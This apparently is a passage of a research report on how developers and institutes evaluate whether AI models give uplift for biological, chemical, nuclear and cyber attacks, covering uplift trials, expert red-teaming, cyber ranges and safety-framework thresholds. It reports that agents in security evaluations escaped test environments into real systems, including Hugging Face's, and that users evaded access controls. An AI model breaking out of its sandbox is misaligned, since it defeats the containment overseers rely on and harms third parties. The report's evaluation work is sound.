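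Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered both surveys, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. If a new trial found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%. These are opinions about a rare event, but they suggest that a large uplift would make forecasters more worried, though they would still consider such an outbreak unlikely.

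### Lessons for later trials

METR, which had a researcher among the trial's senior authors, concludes from it that careful trials are too slow to inform each new release. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. METR therefore proposes running separate trials about every six months to check whether the quicker benchmark tests are still a good guide. A company could then tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. This would not work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

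METR also concludes that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can organise such a study. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The trial also took four people more than a year of concentrated work. METR adds that once a team has recruited participants, giving them another model is straightforward. Comparing models would be harder, because dividing the same participants into more groups would further reduce the trial's statistical power.

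METR also warns that a trial could underestimate what people will eventually do with the model tested. Participants may need months to learn to use a new model well, and other companies may build tools after the trial that make it more useful. Since safeguards also take months to develop, METR advises companies to build and test them before a trial shows that they are urgently needed.

Active Site's trial tested only whether novices could carry out established methods. Testing whether models help teams of experts design something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed standard for success in research that nobody has done before. METR wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

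## Do models help trained scientists, and can they devise new threats?

Biologists with doctorates write better laboratory protocols when they can use a language model, but even the best protocols in a 2026 trial contained errors that would have made them fail. Experts who have asked recent models for ideas for new threats have mostly found the models weak at this. Nearly all the evidence comes from developers' own tests of plans on paper. By mid-2026, nobody had published a trial of whether models help experts in a wet lab, and none appears to have come out since.

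### Trials of written protocols

In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4 raised experts' scores slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Anthropic has reported larger effects for its own, later models in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models.

Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, in which people with doctoral-level training in biology wrote a step-by-step protocol for producing a virus that is difficult to make. Ten of them had the model and 11 had only the internet. Deloitte designed the trial and its grading scheme. Graders scored each protocol as a whole and counted how many of 18 listed critical failures it contained, each of which would ruin the procedure.

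| Model | Average score | Ratio to internet-only group | Critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. The extra time probably helped people with and without the model, so Anthropic compared each model's users only with the internet-only group in the same trial. The ratios imply that the internet-only group averaged about 34% in the Opus 4.5 trial (66.8 ÷ 1.97) and about 27% in the Opus 4 trial (49.8 ÷ 1.82).

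Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic decided that a ratio above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of growing ability. Opus 4.5 met neither condition, but its ratio would have reached 2 if the internet-only group had averaged half a percentage point lower. With only 11 people in that group, chance could easily shift the average by several points. The trial suggests that the model roughly doubled scores, and the ratio falling just short of 2 means little.

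In 2026, Anthropic ran the exercise again with a safeguards-off version of Claude Mythos Preview. Participants could work for 16 hours over three days. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten people with Opus 4.6, and they wrote significantly better protocols than the six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical failures. Groups this small give noisy results. People with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people with the older Opus 4.5, though they also had one day less to work.

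Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview result in terms of critical failures. Secondary accounts give average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7. If those scores are right, the ratio was lower than for Opus 4.5, even though people with Mythos Preview had fewer critical failures. The ratio of total points can therefore fall while the protocols get closer to working.

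Mythos Preview also attempted the task alone five times, with extra tools, and averaged 4.0 critical failures. Every attempt did at least as well as the median biologist who had the model. Novices often did worse with models than the models did alone, and on this task people with doctorates also added little to what the model could do alone.

By the time of the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic had made its condition for a notable result stricter, now looking for an average below 1.8 critical failures and no longer using a ratio. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which missed this mark but would have met the one for Opus 4.5. The company had warned that it might revise the original marks, which it considered highly conservative. It had also changed the purpose of the trial, which had helped to decide whether Opus 4.5 needed a higher level of protection but for Mythos Preview served as evidence about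 known weapons, against which the company already had protections.

In a rough calculation that treats the 18 possible failures as independent and equally likely, an average of 4.5 failures means that each occurs in 25% of protocols, and only about 0.6% of protocols would avoid all of them (0.75^18). At an average of 1.8, each occurs in 10% of protocols, and about 15% would avoid all of them (0.9^18). At Mythos Preview's average, about 0.7% would. Someone who noticed and repaired errors along the way would do better than these figures suggest, but Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be difficult for experts to carry out.

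In a separate trial, ten biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. External experts found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and thought the results were similar to those with earlier models. Anthropic describes no comparison group without the model, so the trial tested whether people could reach a fixed standard, not how much the model helped them. Secondary accounts sometimes misattribute this trial's finding that graders judged no plan fully viable to the previous trial.

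### How experts rate the help they get

Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, work through weapon scenarios with Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it provides insights that few people in the world could. The median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

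Most of these specialists produced plans that they thought had only narrow gaps, unlike the ten biologists in the scenario trial. This result is weak evidence about the model, because Anthropic accepts that such specialists can produce credible plans without it. But the contrast suggests that Mythos Preview did not substitute for the specialists' expertise.

Several specialists independently noticed that the model helped most in the subjects they knew least about. If they were right, a scientist trained in one field could use a model instead of a team to cover the neighbouring fields a project requires. But one of them pointed out that people are also worst at spotting errors in unfamiliar subjects, so the help may have seemed better than it was.

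Ratings have hardly changed with newer models. Biology experts again gave a median rating of 2 to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic tested in 2026, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model the same or lower. Two of the three chemistry experts gave it a 3, and the other gave it a 0. The five-point scale is coarse, so a model could save an expert twice as much time as the one before it and still get a 2.

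Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained below its threshold for help with new weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several of its weaknesses.

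One exercise with Mythos 5.1 tested more directly whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise. Anthropic and the firm Frontier Design Group paired each of five biologists with someone skilled at using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease, a harmless task that required much of the same research skill as harmful work would.

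The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest mark for innovation. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. These results suggest that a model can close much of the gap between a generalist and a specialist. But there were only five teams, and all of them used a model, so the results do not show how much of the generalists' success was due to Mythos 5.1. Each team also had an expert user of models, which may have mattered a great deal, because novices often use models poorly.

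The specialists' remaining advantage was noticing what the model missed, such as a technical trade-off. Other testers of Mythos 5.1 found similar problems. The model almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misstated what the cited papers had found. Some of its quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others turned out to be guesses. It told users that practical obstacles would not matter, then readily revised its plans when someone objected. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them into the next step.

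These weaknesses may partly reflect the version tested. Most human testing of Mythos 5.1 used an earlier version with safeguards off, and Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat worse judgement than the released model. The company saw the same kinds of errors in the released model, but says the difference between versions modestly reduces its confidence in its assessment.

### Testing for novelty without asking for a weapon

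Evaluators can check answers about a known virus against published work, but they have no reference answers for a threat that does not exist. Asking a model to devise such a threat could also produce information that evaluators want to keep out of circulation, and testing whether the idea works could mean building it. Evaluators therefore test related abilities on harmless problems.

An early attempt was SecureBio's set of "creative biology" questions, which require unusual knowledge about how to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4.5 scored 52%, compared with 14% for PhD biologists who answered some of the questions. A low score would have been reassuring, since a model that fails at harmless creative work is unlikely to succeed at the harmful kind, but Anthropic could not decide what score would be worrying. The company had dropped the questions by the time it tested Mythos Preview and relied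 more on experts' judgement.

OpenAI has tried two other approaches with GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which it considers exploratory. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of one, Bio-Probe, which uses 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026. The academics have not made the results public, so the model cannot have memorised them. It reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. A model that did this well could help people choose which experiments to run, whatever their aims.

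Twenty-one results are too few to detect a small advantage. Someone who tossed a coin for each hypothesis would get 15 or more right about 4% of the time, so a model would need at least 15 correct predictions (71%) to be clearly better than chance. Even that score could be misleading, because scientists often test ideas they expect to work. If 15 of the 21 hypotheses were supported, a model could get 15 right by predicting success every time. Results from the same academic may also be related, which would make the test even less informative.

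OpenAI's other test, EUREKA-Bench, requires the model to develop a new computational method for predicting, for example, how stable a protein is or how genes are regulated. OpenAI measures the method's accuracy on data held back from the model and grades its novelty separately, because a method can have one without the other. OpenAI uses the test because it thinks open-ended creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee. But a model, like a person, could be very good at designing prediction methods and still be poor at conceiving experiments.

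Anthropic tests its models on prediction and design tasks from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that engineers gene therapies with AI. In one task, the model receives a small set of measurements for unpublished RNA sequences, then has to predict the measurements for other sequences and design new ones that would score as high as possible. Dyno had already given this task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos Preview's average was in the top quarter of the human results for both prediction and design. Anthropic reports that one of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts beat the best person at prediction.

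In a second task, the model must predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble properly. Mythos 5.1, using reasoning alone, did better than an established biological AI model applied in a simple way. It had no measurements to learn from in that condition, so it must have relied on general knowledge of biology and physics.

Protein and virus engineers need these skills. Anthropic regards the tasks as an early indicator of the ability to design new sequences, with success at them necessary but not sufficient for that ability. In each task, someone else had already chosen the goal and the measure of success, and experts find models weakest at making those choices. The testers of Mythos 5.1 reported that it returned to the same design however they phrased the request and rarely suggested anything they considered new.

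### Two experts look for dangerous ideas

For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get the model to produce sensitive, non-public information about existing and new biological threats. They worked under tight security with a version that had no safeguards, and kept their prompts brief and open-ended to imitate someone without specialist knowledge who is searching for an idea to pursue.

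Turner quotes their conclusion that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". They found that it had difficulty combining known concepts into creative or new scenarios. OpenAI has kept the specific findings secret because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas.

Two experts can show that a model is able to do something, because one convincing example is enough, but they cannot show that it is unable to. If a model produced a dangerous new idea in 2% of conversations, for example, experts who held 30 conversations would have about a 55% chance (0.98^30) of never seeing one. They might also see one and fail to recognise it, because without doing the experiment it is hard to judge whether a new idea would work.

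The brief prompts also limit the verdict, because the exercise is evidence about what a vague request from a beginner would produce. A trained scientist could supply half of an idea and ask the model to develop the rest, which is closer to the danger that OpenAI's "Critical" level is meant to capture. Anthropic had a bioengineering and biosecurity expert question Opus 4.5 over two days. The expert judged some of the model's ideas for enhanced threats credible, which Anthropic called a preliminary early warning sign. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about a year later and is stronger in most respects, so the disagreement may be due more to the experts and their methods than to the models.

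The verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra is more convincing because it agrees with most of the other evidence. The larger panels that tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1, models from a different company, also found few original ideas. But these judgements cover only language models, and an expert could get original designs from other tools. Bettelheim and Owens report that in August 2026 a Stanford team described using a different kind of generative AI to design a synthetic virus not seen in nature.

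### Five cases from real use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives evidence of how trained people use models outside tests. It includes the five cases, mentioned earlier, of scientists whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards in response.

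The users appear to have been working scientists. Two of the cases involved research to enhance dangerous viruses, which scientists also do to understand how pandemics might start. Bettelheim and Owens quote the company as saying that the state actors linked to the work "routinely evade our access controls".

Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate or nefarious. Sophisticated users can hide their motives. Evading access controls is suspicious, but it is not strong evidence of a weapons programme, because a scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer its models would have to evade the controls to use them for any kind of research.

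Anthropic claimed only that the work could have supported the development of biological weapons, but some press accounts went further. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes researchers who used the models "to develop biological weapons". Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

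Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of what happened. The company chose the cases in its report because they were the most notable and novel it had found, so they don't show how common such use is, and they are less likely to include people who are better at hiding their aims. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant, although its admission that scientists with state links got round its controls is unflattering.

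The cases show that trained scientists doing sensitive work wanted a model's help enough to get round restrictions. They are weaker evidence of uplift, because they do not show how far the same people would have got without the model. Experts with a laboratory and colleagues would probably have got a long way. The scientists in the biology cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the company's strongest models, the Mythos and Fable series, so the expert ratings of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 do not directly indicate how much help they received.

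Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic expects protecting this kind of help to require checks on users' accounts and institutions, because the purpose of a request is often unclear from the request alone. Anthropic already distinguishes between users of its newest models. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

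## How do chemical, nuclear and software threats compare with biological ones?

Nearly all the trials described so far concern biology. Attackers face different obstacles with chemical, nuclear and software threats, and evaluators can test some of the relevant abilities much more directly. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Threat | Is missing knowledge or skill the main obstacle? | Materials and facilities | Possible harm | How evaluators test models |
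|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Often | Largely ordinary laboratory supplies | An epidemic | Questions, written plans and harmless stand-ins |
| Chemical | Partly | Some key ingredients under treaty controls | Limited by the amount made | Mostly questions and expert judgement |
| Radiological | Seldom | Licensed radioactive sources | Usually few deaths, but costly contamination | Mostly in private, with governments |
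| Nuclear | Seldom | Fissile material that states guard | Destruction of a city | Mostly in secret, with governments |
| Software | Almost always | A computer and a connection | Worldwide disruption, mainly economic | Complete attacks on simulated networks |

Since models mainly supply knowledge and skill, software is the most exposed of these domains and nuclear weapons the least.

### Chemical weapons

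Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed, but the cult did make a chemical weapon. Its nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. The cult had trained chemists, a lot of money and its own plant, so the case does not show that such weapons are easy to make. But the same organisation got much further with chemistry than with biology, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that living material is unusually hard to work with.

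Materials are more of an obstacle for chemical weapons than for biological ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its member states to declare certain chemicals and facilities and accept inspections, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system.

Chemical attacks are limited in scale, which helps explain why developers prioritize biology even if a chemical attack is more likely. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of a chemical attack that kills 20 people from 1% to 10%. That would add 1.8 expected deaths a year (0.09 × 20). If the same model raised the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people from 0.001% to 0.002%, it would add 10 expected deaths a year (0.00001 × 1,000,000).

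Public testing of models on chemistry is limited. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-weight coding model, treats chemical and biological risk as a single domain. Only one of the ten question sets Meta used covers chemistry by name: the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test with about three biology questions for every chemistry question. Meta's model did no better than other open models across the tests, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe, though the evidence for chemistry comes largely from the chemistry questions in that one test.

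Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it ran no specific chemical tests of its own because it prioritized biology. By 2026 it was asking chemists to rate its models, including Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute lists chemistry as a separate research area and has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems across its areas of work.

There are practical reasons to assess chemical and biological threats together. Toxins belong to both domains, and many of the worrying abilities, such as planning and troubleshooting laboratory work, are the same. Developers can also use the same kinds of filters and account checks for both. If a developer has already added strong protections against biological misuse, and these also cover chemistry, a separate chemical rating would change little.

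A joint assessment of biology and chemistry can mislead because a model may be better at one than the other. Two of the three chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help higher than the typical biologist did. Three people are too few to establish a difference, but their ratings don't support treating a biology score as a safe upper limit for chemistry.

Meta's framework also separates chemical from biological weapons by scale of harm. Its medium-impact scenario covers both, in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, but its high-impact scenario covers only biological weapons, made by highly skilled people.

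### Nuclear and radiological weapons

In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran something like an early uplift trial. It asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources, and weapons scientists judged their design credible. Secrecy about design was therefore already a weak barrier for trained physicists. The need to obtain fissile material was a stronger barrier, and a language model cannot supply that material.

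A model could still help a state that has fissile material, or is trying to produce it, by speeding up calculations and engineering. Better models therefore raise the nuclear risk mainly through state programmes, which already have experts and do not depend on public chatbots.

Radioactive sources are much easier to find than fissile material because hospitals and industry use them, but they do far less damage. In 1987, an abandoned radiotherapy source in the Brazilian city of Goiânia contaminated about 250 people and killed four. The clean-up was large and public alarm was widespread, but such an accident cannot grow the way an epidemic can. However well a language model explains radiation, its user still has to obtain a source.

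Secrecy limits the public evidence about nuclear risk more than it limits the risk itself. US law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret even if a private person produces it. An AI company's staff therefore usually can't write a realistic test or check the answers, and publishing the results could reveal which answers were right.

Developers have turned to government laboratories for this reason. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. According to the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic does not run its own nuclear and radiological evaluations. The NNSA tests the models and gives the company only general findings and advice, and Anthropic does not publish the results.

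The two organisations have also built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. As Anthropic explained in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025), the NNSA's experts contributed without revealing secrets, by supplying a list of warning signs that could be shared with staff without security clearance. Anthropic used the list to develop the classifier, which was right 96% of the time in early tests.

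OpenAI has also worked with weapons laboratories. Los Alamos, which ran the small biology pilot with o1, agreed in 2025 to install one of the company's reasoning models on a supercomputer it shares with two other laboratories. The project mainly uses AI for research, including on nuclear security, and has produced little public evidence about misuse.

Because the test results are secret, outsiders have almost no way to judge how much a current model knows about nuclear weapons. The argument that the risk is low depends on controls over nuclear materials, so it would hold even if the results were alarming but would weaken if those controls failed.

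### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

Attacking software requires no rare materials, so the main obstacle is skill. Like a pathogen, malicious software can copy itself. The NotPetya attack spread around the world in 2017 and caused damage that US officials put at about $10 billion. But software makers can often release a fix within days, and most cyberattacks cause financial losses rather than deaths.

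Evaluators can also test software threats more directly. They can let a model attack a copy of a program or a simulated network and see whether it succeeds.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its safety framework. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had rated no earlier model above "High". Two days after confirming the rating, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

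OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

The first was automated tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026. On this version, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

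OpenAI's other evidence came from experts who tested Astra on hardened software, which is configured to resist attack. Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. In an operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control. These are real programs, so the results are much closer to actual harm than a score on a set of questions. In its announcement, OpenAI did not report how many attempts Astra made or how much the experts guided it, which makes it harder to judge how reliably Astra could do this alone.

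Irregular, an outside firm that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, worked with OpenAI on the evaluation in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses current software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
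| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. The overall improvement is still clear, and Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices.

Irregular also concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rating, which depends on success against hardened systems. Irregular may have applied a stricter standard. In its browser test, for example, it switched off one of the usual protections and did not count the result as a complete compromise. OpenAI's experts may also have brought out more of the model's ability. A rating can depend on what evaluators mean by "hardened", even in the domain that is easiest to test.

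### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model attempts a complete attack, from first access to a final goal. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step AISI range that represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need about a 96% chance of passing each one to finish three times in ten (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30).

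AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

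The results came out on 1 December 2026, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and made some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

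Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). The runs are weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against a different company, because they all took place on the same network.

Several conditions also favoured the models. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave them more initial access than intended, which a real attacker would have to obtain first. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a company's security team might notice an intruder that was active for 15 hours.

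The lack of defenders in Zero Energy may matter a good deal, because models did not have to avoid detection. Irregular tested that skill separately, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular did not report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be better at it.

According to Constantin, AISI nevertheless thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. That seems reasonable, because the rating concerns what a model can do rather than which requests the public version refuses. The NCSC titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

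### The HAWK result and general mathematical skill

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

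Cryptographers measure the strength of a key in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would reduce the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery harmed no one and probably prevented trouble later. The same skill could expose a system people already rely on. That skill is mainly mathematical, and developers want models to have it for many other reasons. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's similar view that hacking abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. Leaving hacking out of training data would therefore be as incomplete a remedy as leaving out virology.

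### Demonstrated attacks and biological proxies

A cyber range measures something close to the overall chance of success in Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain, because the model must complete every step. Evaluators of biological risk measure only some of the steps, usually with harmless stand-ins, and estimate the rest. Even Active Site's trial tested its tasks separately.

Software tests can also require far less reasoning about uplift than biological ones, because the user's skill matters much less when a model completes an attack unaided. Someone still has to set up the system and get past its safeguards.

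Developers can resolve doubts about a model's cyber capabilities faster than doubts about its biological ones. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out a Critical cyber rating to confirming it. Developers who added biological protections in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger have had no comparable test to settle the question. A biological rating can therefore be far too high or far too low, and a precautionary one is not evidence that the model can do what the threshold describes.

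Some software ratings have weaker support. Meta tested its coding model on short hacking puzzles and practice machines, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* acknowledges that these tests did not measure performance in a realistic company network. Proxies like these raise many of the same questions as biology benchmarks.

Testing is not always safe either. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. In one case, agents taking an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A simulated network contains the harm only if the model cannot get out of it, which becomes harder to guarantee as models improve.

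Developers can also check software ratings against real attacks. In September 2026, software makers were repairing flaws at a record rate, but Martin noted that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and that their tools gave them no new abilities. So the first visible increase came from carrying out ordinary attacks faster and more cheaply, rather than from the kind of skill that earned GPT-6 Astra its rating. Developers have no similar record of incidents for checking biological ratings, because biological misuse is so rare.

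## Where do developers set their thresholds of concern?

Developers cannot test a biological threat as directly as a software attack, so they measure a model's ability using questions and harmless stand-ins, and have to decide in advance what level would worry them. The large companies publish these capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which also state what the company will do when a model crosses one.

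The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the frameworks of six companies. The frameworks typically share a core threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use biological threats, compared with other available resources. The companies word this threshold differently, and most add a second one for models that help experts.

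### The thresholds now in force

The table summarises OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2). Google's framework covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Outcome | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
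| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | They can create a known biological or chemical threat | Strong security, and strong misuse safeguards before outside release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous new threat, or a model that completes a new or regulated one by itself | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
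| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | They can make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | Keep or improve current filters, access controls and security |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Well-resourced teams that lack a world-leading specialist | They can design and use a new weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, or worse | At least equal protections across more uses, and advice to policymakers |
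| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | A material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before outside release |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | As above, with a written safety case and stronger security |
| Meta, High | Low-skilled or high-skilled groups, depending on the scenario | Releasing the model could contribute substantially to a catastrophic attack | Release only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" |
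| Meta, Critical | As for High | Developing the model further could contribute substantially, or releasing it could uniquely enable an attack that safeguards cannot prevent | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable |

Crossing a threshold rarely obliges a company to stop for long. OpenAI's Critical level looks the strictest because it requires the company to halt development, but only until it has specified good enough safeguards. When OpenAI faced a Critical rating in cybersecurity, it paused internal work that lacked the new protections, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It released the model two days after confirming the rating.

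The frameworks also differ in the weapons they cover. Google's thresholds include radiological and nuclear weapons, while the others in the table cover only biological and chemical ones. OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological threats in a separate research category and would decide how to respond in consultation with the US government.

OpenAI last revised its framework in April 2025, when it stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk and kept only the High and Critical levels, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework remained the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document about its legal duties in May 2026.

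Google's April 2026 revision, by contrast, added a tracked level for attacks that would do significant harm without reaching the severe scale of the critical level. Google also raised the security it recommends for models at the critical level, to protect them better against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

Meta's version 2 widened its scenario for high-impact attacks, which the version used for its coding-model report had limited to biological weapons. The scenario now also covers highly skilled groups that make high-impact chemical weapons, but the scenario for weapons with new capabilities is still only biological.

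### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Until February 2026, the company was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to not training or releasing a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a careful company that paused alone might leave AI development to less careful ones.

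Some of Anthropic's commitments still hold whatever its competitors do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main one for biology is to maintain at least the current protections for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds. Anthropic also expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its industry-wide standard for known weapons.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it commits to is wider for models that could help create new weapons. It recommends that developers protect these models well enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing or misusing them, but it commits itself only to protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It has also promised to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors, but that promise covers only models that can automate or dramatically speed up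 AI research. Crossing a biological threshold would not trigger it, though the company says it might pause in other cases too.

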